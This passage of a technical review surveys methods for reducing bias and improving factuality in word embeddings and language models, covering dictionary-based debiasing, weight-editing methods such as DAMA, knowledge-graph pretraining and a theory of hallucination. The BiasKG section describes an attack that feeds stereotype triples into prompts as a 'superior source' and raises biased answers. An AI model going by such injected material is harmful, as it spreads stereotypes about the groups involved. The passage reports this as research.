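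The definition also depends on usage. WordNet supplies its words, but their vectors come from the same text as all the other word vectors, so if "sick" or "care" is associated with women in that text, the definition of "nurse" will be too. The remainder φ contains everything the definition leaves out, harmful or not, so it includes nurses' blue clothing as well as their dresses.

### Bias scores and word similarity

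Kaneko and Bollegala trained an encoder for each of three well-known sets of word embeddings: Word2Vec (from Google News), GloVe (from web pages) and fastText (from Wikipedia and news). Each encoder learned from 54,000 to 65,000 dictionary words in under an hour and could then process words that aren't in WordNet.

Their main measure was the Word Embedding Association Test, which Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan introduced in 2017. It checks, for example, whether European names lie closer to pleasant words than African American names do, and a score of zero means no difference.

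| Comparison | Word2Vec | GloVe | fastText |
|---|---|---|---|
| European and African American names | 0.46 → 0.16 | 1.33 → 1.04 | 0.79 → 0.46 |
| Male and female names | 1.91 → 1.87 | 1.86 → 1.85 | 1.65 → 1.42 |
| Mathematics and art | 0.85 → 0.53 | 0.43 → 0.82 | 1.14 → 0.86 |
| Science and art | 1.18 → 0.96 | 1.21 → 1.44 | 1.16 → 0.88 |
| Flowers and insects | 1.46 → 1.35 | 1.48 → 1.54 | 1.29 → 1.09 |

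Racial bias fell in all three sets. The gap between male and female names hardly changed in two of them, and GloVe's association of mathematics with one gender nearly doubled. The method also weakened a harmless preference for flowers over insects in two of the three sets.

Methods that start from a list of gendered words did better on gender than the dictionary did. In a separate comparison on another version of GloVe, Bolukbasi's method lowered the science and art score from 1.22 to −0.11, while the dictionary lowered it only to 1.05. But of the four methods compared, only the dictionary lowered the scores on all five tests.

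Bias may also remain despite better scores of this kind. Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg argued in 2019 that earlier debiasing methods hid gender bias in embeddings without removing it, because words with the same gender bias before debiasing still sat close together afterwards. Kaneko and Bollegala cite this as a weakness of word lists, but report no such test of their own method. They did try the new embeddings in a program that works out whom a pronoun refers to. On the harder sentences, the program did better when the pronoun fitted a gender stereotype. With the new embeddings, this gap fell from 20.2 points to 18.9 for Word2Vec and from 19.9 to 17.4 for GloVe, but stayed at 18.1 for fastText.

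The dictionary was better at improving how the embeddings represented ordinary word meanings. On SimLex, a set of word pairs that people have rated for similarity, GloVe's correlation with the ratings rose from 0.395 to 0.451, and scores on the other two sets also improved. Results on analogy questions were mixed, with GloVe gaining slightly and fastText losing up to 3.4 percentage points.

### ConceptNet Numberbatch

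An earlier project, Numberbatch, combined text with a much larger stock of curated knowledge. Robyn Speer and colleagues at Luminoso Technologies built this set of word embeddings using ConceptNet, a partly crowd-sourced knowledge graph of everyday facts and word relations. They started with existing vectors, including Word2Vec and GloVe, and adjusted them by retrofitting, which moves the vectors of words linked in the graph closer together. Speer discusses retrofitting in ConceptNet's *Word Embeddings*.

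Numberbatch is often less prejudiced than competing word embeddings, but its graph may not be the only reason. Speer, Chin and colleagues explain in *ConceptNet Numberbatch* that, from version 17.04 (April 2017) onwards, the build includes a separate algorithmic step to find and reduce biases such as stereotypes. The release notes for ConceptNet 19.08 report that a test by Chris Sweeney and Maryam Najafian found fairer associations between nationalities or religions and sentiment words in Numberbatch than in other embeddings. The test measured the finished embeddings, so it can't show how much the graph and the debiasing step each contributed. The release notes also acknowledge that algorithmic debiasing is "insufficient to solve the problem".

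The evidence for the graph is stronger on similarity. A Numberbatch system won both parts of a 2017 competition on judging how related two words are, in several languages. A rule for guessing at unfamiliar words made a difference of about 10%, but Numberbatch still beat Word2Vec and fastText when Speer switched the rule off. This comparison doesn't completely isolate the graph's effect, because Numberbatch also combines several sets of vectors.

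### One vector for each sense

Ordinary embeddings give an ambiguous word a single vector that mixes all its senses. Some prejudice may come from this mixing and disappear if each dictionary sense has its own vector. Zhou, Kaneko and Bollegala (2022), in *Sense Embeddings are also Biased*, tested two sets of sense embeddings, LMMS and ARES. For comparison, they averaged each word's sense vectors into one.

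The sense vectors scored worse than the averages on every association test in the study. On mathematics and art, for instance, they scored 1.83 against 1.52 for LMMS and 1.45 against 0.98 for ARES. The scoring method may partly explain this, because it compared every sense of one word with every sense of the other and kept the highest similarity. On a different test of gender associations, the sense vectors did better than the averages (0.41 against 0.53 for LMMS).

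Separating senses helped to locate the prejudice. In LMMS, "black" as a race had a bias score of 4.64 and "black" as a colour 1.64, while the averaged vector scored 5.36. Occupations such as "engineer" and "nurse" showed more gender bias as nouns, which name people, than as verbs. A dictionary can keep prejudice about people out of a word's other senses, but the prejudice remains in the sense that refers to people. Zhou and colleagues found much the same in SenseBERT, a language model with extra training to predict WordNet's broad categories of meaning. Its bias was at least as large as the original BERT's in 8 of 12 comparisons.

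### Keeping gender in "mother" and removing it from "nurse"

Removing gender from every word would damage the language, because being female is part of what "mother" means. Kaneko and Bollegala (2019) built a method that sorted the information in embeddings into feminine, masculine, neutral and stereotypical, and aimed to remove only the stereotypical part. Tomasz Limisiewicz and two colleagues later applied a similar idea to large language models.

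They needed a way to measure the two kinds of gender separately. Bolukbasi's team had given each of several hundred occupations one score for gender in its definition and another for gender by stereotype, both from −1 (female) to +1 (male). "Lifeguard" scores 0 by definition and 0.6 by stereotype. Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2023), in *Debiasing Algorithm through Model Adaptation*, gave the model openings such as "The lifeguard laughed because" and fitted the equation

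P(he) − P(she) = a_s x_s + a_f x_f + b

where x_s and x_f are the stereotype and definition scores. The coefficient a_s shows how strongly stereotypes affect the model's choice of pronoun, and a_f does the same for gender that belongs to the word. An ideal method would bring a_s to zero and leave a_f alone.

Their method, DAMA, edits the model's weights directly. They first scrambled the occupation in the prompt, then restored the output of one layer at a time to see which layers brought the stereotype back. The best candidates were feed-forward layers (which process each token's vector separately) somewhat above the middle of the network. For each of these layers, they found the output vectors that would make the model continue with "he", "she" or "they", and the directions in which stereotyped prompts correlated with them. With those directions as the columns of a matrix B, the projection

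P = I − B(BᵀB)⁻¹Bᵀ

sets everything along them to zero. (If the unwanted direction is vertical, for example, the point (3, 4) becomes (3, 0).) Multiplying a layer's weights by P makes the change permanent without altering the model's size. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, they removed 256 of 4,096 dimensions in each of nine layers.

The edit reduced the stereotype coefficient from 0.235 to −0.005, but unfortunately it also reduced the definitional coefficient from 0.320 to 0.038. Before the edit, LLaMA continued "The boy stayed up because" with "he" 54% of the time. Afterwards it did so 9% of the time, and the most likely next word was "of". Limisiewicz and colleagues had deliberately left words like "boy" out of the prompts they used to find the directions, but the edit still affected those words. The edit was also less effective against stereotypes in another test, which used sentences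 where a pronoun could refer to either of two occupations. The model's accuracy was still 31.5 points higher when the answer fitted a stereotype, down from 40.3.

### Dual debiasing

Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2025), in *Dual Debiasing*, tried to protect definitional gender explicitly. They collected one set of prompts with 219 stereotyped occupations, and another with 13 pairs such as "king" and "queen". They also replaced the way DAMA finds its projection with an existing technique called LEACE, which makes the smallest change to a vector X that removes its correlation with an unwanted signal Z:

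minimise E‖PX − X‖² subject to Cov(PX, Z) = 0

They prove that this would leave definitional gender untouched if, among other conditions, the two kinds of gender lay in directions at right angles. They concede that these conditions are unlikely to hold in a real model, so their practical version keeps the few directions where definitional gender is strong and stereotype relatively weak. A threshold determines how many.

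The overlap was large. In the first edited layer of Llama 2 13B, the method erased 712 directions and kept 12. Across the edited layers, it removed about 99% of the covariance with stereotypes, but also 54% to 69% of the covariance with definitional gender.

The results below include perplexity, the standard score for language modelling, which is the exponential of the average loss (lower is better).

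| Model and method | Stereotype, a_s | Definition, a_f | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B, DAMA | 0.235 → −0.005 | 0.320 → 0.038 | 26.1 → 28.9 |
| LLaMA 65B, DAMA | 0.249 → 0.185 | 0.316 → 0.251 | 19.5 → 20.1 |
| Llama 2 13B, DAMA | 0.244 → 0.099 | 0.322 → 0.160 | 19.7 → 18.9 |
| Llama 2 13B, dual | 0.244 → 0.119 | 0.322 → 0.206 | 19.7 → 19.9 |
| Llama 3 8B, DAMA | 0.262 → 0.069 | 0.333 → 0.090 | not reported |
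| Llama 3 8B, dual | 0.262 → 0.140 | 0.333 → 0.209 | not reported |

In Llama 2 13B, dual debiasing left 64% of the definitional effect and 49% of the stereotype, compared with 50% and 41% for DAMA, which is a slightly better trade-off. In Llama 3, a version with LEACE but no protection for definitional gender left 47% of the definitional effect and 32% of the stereotype, compared with 63% and 53% for the dual version, so in that model the protection mostly reduced how much of both was erased.

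DAMA usually worsened language modelling only slightly. LLaMA 7B's rise in perplexity corresponds to about 0.10 nats of extra loss. Other abilities sometimes declined more, and LLaMA 65B's score on a set of easy school science questions dropped from 73.9% to 67.7%.

Dual debiasing also reduced stereotypes in a translation model, ALMA-R 13B. When a model translates "the doctor" into German, it has to choose between a male and a female form. The accuracy gap between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences fell from 30.5 points to 22.6 in German and from 26.3 to 18.0 in Czech. But in Czech, the gap between male and female sentences grew from 2.1 points to 14.6. Stereotypes vary between languages, which complicates the choice of prompts. Limisiewicz and colleagues point out that in 2021 women made up over 70% of doctors in Lithuania, Latvia and Estonia but only 36% in the United States.

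Resnik's formula for harmful bias requires a representation without forbidden information, and this work comes close to producing one. However, it removes only linear correlation, and a network can also use information in more complicated ways. People also still have to specify in advance that gender should be removed, as they did in 2016.

The dictionary method has no direct equivalent in a large language model, because such a model computes a new vector for "nurse" in every sentence, so there is no single vector to correct. DAMA and dual debiasing work on large models, but dual debiasing has been tested only on models from 2023 and 2024 with at most 13 billion parameters. How well it would work on the much larger and more capable models of 2026 is an open question, and testing it would require access to a model's weights.

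### Words that definitions handle badly

After dictionary-based debiasing, Word2Vec still associated several occupations strongly with women, and Kaneko and Bollegala suspected that the dictionary was partly responsible. One of WordNet's glosses for "nurse" is "a woman who is the custodian of children", and it defines "homemaker" as a wife whose husband earns the family income. Kaneko and Bollegala had found that joining all of a word's glosses worked better overall than using only the most common sense. For "nurse", this added an old sense meaning "nanny" to the definition of a hospital worker. They suggest combining several dictionaries, which would help with one editor's mistake but not with an assumption that all the editors share.

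Even without such lapses, it isn't always clear which words have gender in their definition. Limisiewicz and colleagues treat "chairman" as male by definition, in a pair with "chairwoman", although many speakers have used "chairman" for women. Kaneko and Bollegala treat "hero" and "heroine" the same way in one of their tests, though plenty of people would call a woman a hero. Someone has to decide whether "male" is part of the meaning of "hero" or just a habit, and the debiasing method then applies that decision throughout the model.

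Slurs are harder, and neither team reports a test on them. A dictionary typically defines a slur as an offensive word for a member of some group. If one averaged the words of that definition, as Kaneko and Bollegala do, the slur would end up close to the group's ordinary name, because "offensive" is only one of the words averaged. A model that learned from this might wrongly treat the two as near-synonyms. People learn how bad a slur is from who says it, to whom and with what result. Some groups have also reclaimed slurs for use among themselves, so the same word can be friendly or vicious depending on the speaker. Philosophers disagree about whether the contempt in a slur is part of its meaning, but either way a model needs evidence of usage to handle the word safely.

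Definitions also change. Many dictionaries used to define marriage as the union of a man and a woman, and now include same-sex couples. A model that gave the old entry priority would have treated "his husband" as a contradiction. Lexicographers revise entries like this largely because people have started to use the word differently. A dictionary is itself an edited record of observed usage, and it may be several years behind the text it is supposed to correct.

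## Training on structured knowledge

Facts that a dictionary doesn't include, such as whether bats can see, belong in a knowledge graph. Wikidata, a knowledge graph that volunteers edit, stores a triple such as (Florence Nightingale, occupation, nurse) only once, so a model that learns from triples should depend less on how often people repeat a claim.

Triples can also record a distinction that Resnik thinks models can't get from plain text. A graph can link "nurse" to "healthcare worker" through the relation *subclass of*, and to "blue" through the relation *usually wears*. The relation's name shows that the first link is part of the word's meaning and that the second just happens to be true. It doesn't show which generalisations are acceptable, since a triple about nurses and dresses would look just like the one about blue clothing.

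Researchers have used triples in training in several ways. Some add vectors for people, places and things to the model's input, and others add a second loss that scores triples. A more recent approach leaves the facts out of the loss and teaches the model to look them up. (Triples also supply the facts for PretrainRL, a method that changes the pretraining loss itself.)

### Entity vectors in the input

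Bob Dylan wrote "Blowin' in the Wind" in 1962 and *Chronicles: Volume One* in 2004. A model that has never heard of either work learns from this only that somebody wrote two things. If it knows that one is a song and the other a book, it can work out that Dylan is both a songwriter and an author. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2019), in *ERNIE*, use this example to argue that language models need a graph. (Their model is not Baidu's ERNIE. The two teams picked the name independently.)

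ERNIE extends BERT, which learns by filling in hidden words in a passage, not by predicting the next one. Zhang and colleagues first gave each entity (a person, place, work or other thing) a vector of 100 numbers. They used TransE, a method from 2013 that arranges the vectors so that, for every true triple,

h + r ≈ t

where h is the subject's vector, r the relation's and t the object's. Starting at Florence Nightingale and moving along "occupation" should lead somewhere close to "nurse". They trained the vectors on about 5 million entities and 24 million triples from Wikidata and then froze them.

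Next, they matched names in English Wikipedia to Wikidata entities. In the upper six of ERNIE's twelve layers, the model combines the vector w of a matched name with the vector e of its entity:

f(W₁w + W₂e + b)

Here f is a fixed nonlinear function, and the model learns the matrices W₁ and W₂ and the vector b. To make the model use the entity vectors, Zhang and colleagues added a task to BERT's usual ones. They hid 15% of the matches and trained the model to pick the right entity for each name from those in the passage. In another 5%, they replaced the entity with a random one, because automatic matching makes mistakes. ERNIE started from BERT's weights and trained for one pass over about 4.5 billion tokens of text. It has 114 million parameters, about 4 million more than BERT.

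ERNIE was better than BERT at relation classification, which means identifying how two names in a sentence are related. On the FewRel test, its F1 score (a combination of precision and recall, out of 100) was 88.3, against 84.9 for BERT. Zhang and colleagues had removed FewRel's facts from the graph beforehand, so ERNIE couldn't simply have memorised them. On a second test, TACRED, ERNIE scored 68.0 and BERT 66.0. The gain on FewRel required both the entity vectors and the matching task, since either alone added less than a point. ERNIE scored within a point of BERT on most of the general language tests in the GLUE collection, but it did 2.6 points worse at judging whether sentences are similar and 2.4 points better on a small test of inference.

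One result bears on whether facts can override bad evidence. FIGER, a test of entity types, has 2 million training examples that a program labelled, often wrongly, and 563 test examples that people labelled. BERT got 52.0% of the test examples exactly right, fewer than an older and simpler model, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that BERT had learned the wrong labels. ERNIE got 57.2%, which they take as a sign that the graph kept it from fitting the errors. This is weak support for the proposal, because ERNIE got only 29 more examples right than BERT. ERNIE may also just have been better at recognising types of things, which would have raised its score even with perfect labels.

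In all these tests, the model reads a sentence and answers a question about it. The tests measure whether a graph improves the model's reading, and provide little evidence about whether its own statements would be true.

### A second loss for triples

In ERNIE, the graph's vectors come ready-made from a separate program. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *KEPLER*, put the triples into the language model's own training. KEPLER starts from RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT with about 125 million parameters. To get a vector for an entity, it runs the language model over the opening section of the entity's Wikipedia article. Each relation has a learned vector of its own. The distance

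d = ‖h + r − t‖₁

adds up the absolute differences between h + r and t, so it is small when the model treats the triple as true. The loss for one triple compares this distance with the distance d′ for a false triple, which Wang and colleagues make by replacing the subject or object with a random entity:

L_KE = −ln σ(γ − d) − ln σ(d′ − γ)

As in DPO, σ is the logistic function. The margin γ, which Wang and colleagues set to 4 for language tasks, is the distance that should separate true triples from false ones. They add this loss to the usual one for filling in hidden words, L_MLM, to get the joint loss:

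L = L_KE + L_MLM

Suppose vectors have only two dimensions. Florence Nightingale is at (2, 1) and "occupation" is (1, 3), so h + r is (3, 4). If "nurse" is at (3, 5), the true triple has a distance of 1. The random replacement for "nurse" is Lake Geneva, at (7, 1), which gives a distance of 7. The loss is −ln σ(3) − ln σ(3), or about 0.10. If the positions of "nurse" and Lake Geneva were reversed, the loss would be about 6.10. Because the language model produces h and t, lowering this loss changes the weights that the model uses to process all other text.

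Choosing the false triples at random is a weakness here because most of them are absurd, like the claim that Florence Nightingale worked as a lake. With 4.6 million entities to draw from, random selection will hardly ever pair a truth with the falsehood that people actually believe, which is the pairing that matters in the bats example.

Wang and colleagues built a graph for this, Wikidata5M, with 20.6 million triples and 822 relations. Their text came from Wikipedia and a collection of books and totalled 3.3 billion words, about a tenth of what RoBERTa had originally trained on. To separate the effect of the triples from the effect of the extra training, they also trained a copy of RoBERTa on the same text without the graph.

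| Test | RoBERTa | Extra text only | KEPLER |
|---|---|---|---|
| TACRED: relations in a sentence (F1) | 70.7 | 70.2 | 72.0 |
| OpenEntity: types of entity (F1) | 75.4 | 74.3 | 76.2 |
| MNLI: inference between sentences (%) | 87.5 | 87.1 | 87.2 |
| T-REx: recalling facts (%) | 24.7 | 23.2 | 24.6 |

The triples improved reading again, and general ability hardly changed. The T-REx result in the last row is disappointing. T-REx asks a model to complete statements such as "Paris is the capital of", and its facts come from Wikidata, like KEPLER's training triples. KEPLER beat the copy that had only the extra text, but after training on 20 million triples it recalled no more of these facts than the original RoBERTa. The older BERT scored higher, at 31.1%, and Wang and colleagues think this may be because its vocabulary differs from RoBERTa's. KEPLER did improve on a smaller set of facts from SQuAD,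 a collection of reading questions, scoring 14.3% against RoBERTa's 9.1%.

KEPLER also stored the graph itself poorly. When Wang and colleagues removed an entity from one end of a triple and tested whether the model could predict it, KEPLER ranked the right entity first 10.5% of the time. TransE, which has no language model, did so 17.0% of the time. They point out that TransE had the advantage of training with many more false triples for each true one and many more passes over the data.

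Dropping the text loss and training on triples alone gave much worse results, with the TACRED score falling to 62.0. When the names in each sentence were hidden, so that the model had to rely on the wording, it scored 40.2, against 54.8 for KEPLER. When it was given only the names, it scored 47.0, almost as high as KEPLER's 48.9. The model had kept some facts about the names but lost much of its ability to use the surrounding text. In this design, at least, training on facts can supplement training on observed usage but can't replace it.

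Wang and colleagues also tried WordNet as the graph, which brings the method closer to the dictionary approach. WordNet helped less than Wikidata on TACRED (71.3), and using both graphs (71.5) was no better than using Wikidata alone.

### How much of the graph the models absorbed

KEPLER's score on T-REx suggests that a model can train on a fact without learning it. Hou, Fu and Sachan (2022), in *What Has Been Enhanced in my Knowledge-Enhanced Language Model?*, tried to measure how often this happens. They studied ERNIE and K-Adapter, which adds small modules to a language model and trains them on the facts.

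The probe approximates each entity's vector after training on the graph as a mixture of its old vector and the old vectors of its neighbours in the graph. If the old vector for "Blowin' in the Wind" makes up a good share of Bob Dylan's mixture, the model has probably learned the link between them. Hou and colleagues counted a triple as integrated if the neighbour's share was more than 0.1.

By this measure, both models had integrated fewer than 30% of the triples, and below 0.01% of those involving numbers and dates. Giving the models more data didn't help, and Hou and colleagues conclude that the field needs better methods, not just larger collections of facts. Two checks supported the probe's results. The models performed just as well when the researchers removed the triples that the probe classed as not integrated, and the models did better on test examples that involved integrated triples.

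The 30% figure is still rough. Hou and colleagues chose the threshold by rule of thumb and say that others may prefer a different one. The shares for each entity add up to 1, so at most nine of its neighbours can pass the threshold, even if it has hundreds. The probe also ignores the direction and name of each relation. It can detect that Dylan's vector has moved closer to the song's, but not whether the model learned that he wrote it or sang it. A model can learn an unnamed association like this from ordinary text. The share of triples that the models learned as facts, with the right relation, could therefore be even lower.

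### Looking facts up

Dates and numbers are easy to keep in a database. In *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) built models that look up such facts in a database instead of memorising them. They have also called these "limited memory" language models, which describes the idea better because the aim is to keep specific facts out of the model's weights.

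Zhao and colleagues give the example "Napoleon was born on August 15th, 1769". The knowledge that people have a date of birth is common and applies in many contexts, so it belongs in the model. Napoleon's date is useful only for Napoleon, so it goes in the database. To sort a whole corpus this way, they had GPT-4o mark up 1,000 documents with lookups, such as one for Napoleon's date of birth, and their answers. They then used these documents to train a smaller model with 8 billion parameters, which marked up about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia and produced 54.6 million triples.

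The new models then trained on the marked-up text with next-token prediction, but the loss excluded the answers to the lookups. A model therefore learns when to look up a date and what to write around it, but training doesn't reward it for memorizing the date. After training, when the model writes a lookup, a program searches the database for the closest match and inserts the answer, and the model continues the text.

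Zhao and colleagues trained each model twice, once with lookups and once without. They scored biographies with FActScore, which splits a text into separate claims and measures the share that a trusted source supports, with a penalty for very short answers. For T-REx, they counted an answer as correct if the right word appeared among the first five.

| Model | FActScore, ordinary → lookup | T-REx, ordinary → lookup (%) |
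|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 design, 124M parameters | 10.7 → 20.6 | 41.2 → 54.6 |
| Llama 2 design, 176M | 10.1 → 30.6 | 46.3 → 54.1 |
| GPT-2 design, 355M | 14.4 → 23.9 | 44.9 → 58.7 |
| Llama 2 design, 382M | 14.0 → 31.9 | 52.0 → 58.1 |

The largest lookup model came close to the FActScore of Llama 2 7B, which scored 34.0 and has 18 times as many parameters. On five standard tests of language understanding, the lookup models did about as well as the ordinary ones. The gains in factual precision are large for a change to the loss and the text, but the biographies were still bad, with about two-thirds of the best model's claims unsupported. On a stricter version of T-REx, which accepts only the first token, that model made almost no gain (34.5% to 34.6%).

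Retrieval, the more common way to give a model facts, adds whole documents to its input when it answers. In a comparison at 355 million parameters, a model given four Wikipedia articles scored lower than the lookup model on FActScore (20.1 against 23.9) but much higher on T-REx (75.8% against 58.7%). Zhao and colleagues found that small models often struggle to use retrieved articles and get distracted by irrelevant passages, so retrieval might help a larger model more.

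With the database switched off, the 382M model's FActScore fell to 12.8, slightly below the ordinary model's, so most of the facts in its biographies had come from the database. It still scored 38.5% on T-REx, so it had also learned many facts from the text.

The strongest argument for this design is that people can correct it, because each fact has a single location. Resnik complains that a stereotype in an ordinary model has none. Zhao and colleagues tested this on a benchmark that requires a model to forget some of 200 invented authors. When they deleted the relevant database rows, the model forgot those authors without further training and without getting worse at anything else they measured. The best competing method, which retrains the model, did some damage to its other abilities.

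The same method probably would not work on prejudice, which Zhao and colleagues did not test. Their database holds facts about particular people and things, while knowledge that generalises stays in the weights by design. "Nurses are women" is a generalisation, so the model would still learn it from the text with the ordinary loss.

The database can also contain false claims from the text. The procedure for marking up the corpus filters out lookups that are badly formed, too specific or unsupported by their context, but it doesn't check whether the answers are true. This matters less for Wikipedia than it would for the open web. If Zhao and colleagues had applied the procedure to the 100 texts about bats, most of the entries on bats' eyesight would be wrong.

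Work on graphs in pretraining continues, though few examples are recent. *Position* (2026), a paper on how graphs can help language models, cites systems such as KnowBert, which adds a layer to BERT that looks up entities, and Trelm, which saves time by finding the parts of a model that store facts and updating only those. *Position* presents adapting a finished model as the practical alternative because pretraining is so expensive. ERNIE, KEPLER and the lookup models all have fewer than 400 million parameters. These gains may not carry over to today's chatbots, which are much larger and start with far more knowledge.

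### A direct claim about bias

None of these experiments measured social bias. *Detecting and Mitigating Bias in LLMs through Knowledge Graph-Augmented Training* (Kumar, Kumar and Shalini, 2025), from the company Althire AI, claims that training on a knowledge graph reduces it. Its argument resembles Resnik's, with structured knowledge as the remedy. If its results were solid, they would be the most direct evidence available for this part of the proposal.

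Kumar and colleagues say they turned knowledge graphs into vectors with a neural network, joined these to GPT-4's own vectors, and fine-tuned the model for 10 passes over the data. Joining the vectors would require access to GPT-4's weights, which OpenAI has never released, and they don't explain how they got it. They describe the graphs only as "domain-specific" and give neither names nor sizes, so nobody could repeat the experiment.

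The paper is also unclear about which datasets it uses. The abstract lists Bias in Bios (short biographies labelled by occupation), Gender Shades and FairFace. The methods section keeps Bias in Bios but replaces the other two with CelebA (celebrity photographs) and COMPAS (criminal records and predictions of reoffending). The written results cover only Bias in Bios and COMPAS.

| Dataset | Reported change |
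|---|---|
| Bias in Bios | Demographic parity up 15%, accuracy up 5% |
| COMPAS | Equal opportunity up 10%, racial bias down 7% |

Kumar and colleagues don't say whether these are percentage points or relative changes, or how they measured "racial bias". They report no repeated runs. They tested the model's abilities only by its accuracy on the bias data, so the fine-tuning could have damaged its reasoning or general knowledge without anyone noticing.

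Even if the reported gains are accurate, they can't be credited to the graph, because the same experiment used two existing techniques for reducing bias. One was counterfactual data, which adds copies of examples with details such as gender changed. The other was adversarial training, which penalises the model if a second network can work out a person's group from its output. Kumar and colleagues compare the model before and after, but never test these two techniques without the graph. The evidence from ConceptNet Numberbatch has the same gap. A good experiment would include that comparison, and perhaps also a scrambled graph, with the same entities wrongly connected. If the scrambled graph worked just as well, the facts in the real one would not be the reason for the improvement.

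Demographic parity is also an odd measure of success for a method that relies on facts. It requires a model to give a label equally often to each group. Suppose 20 of the 100 women and 2 of the 100 men in a set of biographies are nurses. A model that identified every nurse correctly would apply the label to 20% of the women and 2% of the men, so it would fail. It would satisfy equal opportunity, which requires only that the model find the same share of the real nurses in each group. A rise in demographic parity could therefore mean the model had become less accurate.

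Kumar and colleagues seem to want something other than a plain record of facts. They describe a graph "balanced between different demographics" that leaves out biased relationships. Whoever builds such a graph decides which associations the model should have. The resulting model might well be less prejudiced, but because of those decisions and not because the graph is factual.

The paper's references are unreliable too. For instance, the entry for *ERNIE* lists the wrong authors and conference. Overall, the paper provides almost no evidence that knowledge graphs reduce social bias.

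### Who the graphs record

Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that a biased graph could introduce new biases. Kraft and Usbeck (2022) reviewed 18 papers on this subject in *The Lifecycle of "Facts"* and concluded that the commonly used graphs are biased.

The clearest example is Wikidata, which supplied the triples for both ERNIE and KEPLER. About 70% of the people in it are male and 20% female, with no gender recorded for most of the rest. This gap exists partly because fewer women in the past had the chance to become famous, and partly because of Wikipedia, where most editors are white men and where women face a higher barrier to getting a biography. Editors also apply ethnic labels unevenly. The most common label is Greek for historical figures and African American for modern ones, which probably reflects whose ethnicity people think worth mentioning, not the size of the groups.

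All of these triples could be true, because the skew comes from which facts the volunteers entered. The volunteers also disagree about some facts, such as whether Catalonia is part of Spain. A model that learns from the whole graph also learns the proportions of facts in it. Kraft and Usbeck describe a 2020 study by Bourli and Pitoura, who trained TransE on Wikidata and looked for analogies between men's and women's occupations. The strongest was that woman is to fashion model as man is to businessperson. Other analogies near the top were less stereotyped, and nobody rated them systematically. Still, ERNIE's entity vectors also come from TransE and Wikidata, so they may contain similar associations.

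This weakens the idea that training on triples stops frequency from influencing a model. Each fact appears only once, but there are many more facts about men than about women, and any method that turns a graph into vectors summarises how often things are connected.

Automatic extraction adds errors of its own. Kraft and Usbeck cite a test in which a popular program for finding names in text made more mistakes with women's names than with men's. Another study found that several such programs did worse on average with non-white names than with white ones. A database like the one Zhao and colleagues built could have the same gaps if the model that marks up the text has similar weaknesses.

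Kraft and Usbeck also doubt that a perfectly accurate graph would be fair. A list of American presidents that contains only men is correct. A model that generalises from it may predict that a woman can't become president, which is false under American law. The error is in the inference, so checking each triple would not catch it.

### Stereotypes as triples

People can also build prejudice into a graph on purpose. *BiasKG* (Luo, Ghawanmeh and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to convert an existing collection of stereotypes into a knowledge graph with 51,371 triples. In the paper's illustration, the insult that black women are "basic" becomes (black women, are, basic). This triple has the same form as (Florence Nightingale, occupation, nurse), so a program that processes triples would accept both.

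They searched this graph for triples relevant to a question and put them in the prompt, with an instruction to treat them as a superior source of knowledge. They did not train any model on the graph. The questions came from BBQ, a benchmark of short scenarios designed to elicit stereotyped answers. GPT-4's rate of biased answers rose from 1.6% to 8.9% when it gave no explanation. Mistral 7B's rose from 36.3% to 59.7% when it had to explain its answers, but fell slightly, from 48.3% to 46.2%, when it didn't.

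The abstract of *BiasKG* claims that bias increased in all the models, but the results section makes an exception for the two Llama 2 models. In the tests without explanations, the smaller one's rate of biased answers fell from 63.2% before the attack to 43.4% after it, mainly because over a third of its responses no longer counted as valid answers. Many of the invalid responses in the study were refusals.

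Because the prompt told the models to trust the triples, the experiment partly measured how readily they follow instructions, and training on the same graph might have a different effect. Nobody would knowingly train a chatbot on BiasKG, but a program that extracts triples from web pages could easily produce some of the same ones, because people write such things online. The database would then store them alongside facts such as Napoleon's date of birth.

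## Choosing and labelling the training text

Next-token prediction rewards a model for matching its training text, so an obvious remedy is to keep the objective and supply truer text. Lee and colleagues tried training on Wikipedia alone, and Meta has had another model rewrite the text. Developers could also keep the false passages and label them. Removing false texts helped in the bats example, but even a perfect filter would leave the errors that don't come from false text.

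### Errors from error-free text

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model trained on error-free text will still produce falsehoods. A model that writes only valid statements can in effect tell valid statements from false ones, so if the training text doesn't contain enough information to tell them apart, the model will write some false ones.

Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible false ones. The judging test draws half its statements from the training distribution and half at random from E. Any language model can take this test by a simple rule: call a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. Then

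error rate ≥ 2 × (share of the test judged wrongly) − |V|/|E| − δ

where δ measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it calls valid and their actual share of the text distribution.

Suppose there are 1,000 people, all equally likely to come up, and the training text gives the birthdays of only 500, which the model has learned perfectly. For each of the others, it spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates, so each date gets 1/365,000. There are 364,000 false birthday statements, which puts the threshold at 1/364,000, and the true birthdays of the 500 missing people fall just below it. The model therefore misjudges half the valid statements, or a quarter of the test. With δ at zero, the formula gives a minimum error rate of 0.497. The model's actual rate is 0.499, because it guesses for half the people and one guess in 365 is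 right.

We can estimate how much a training text leaves out from the facts that appear in it only once. Suppose a text contains ten birthday notices, with five for Einstein, three for Marie Curie and one each for two strangers. A method that goes back to Alan Turing uses the share of notices about people who appear once, here 20%, to estimate the chance that the next notice will be about somebody new. The model may remember both strangers' birthdays, but the share of such notices indicates how many other people the text leaves out. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

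That figure is an approximation for large amounts of text. The theorem subtracts a correction of (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples, and a much smaller one for lucky guesses. For a perfectly calibrated model and a 20% rate of single appearances, the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 8% with a million examples and about 18% with 100 million. With ten notices, the formula gives no minimum. The theorem also assumes that the facts follow no pattern. This is true of birthdays but not of spelling, which models rarely get wrong.

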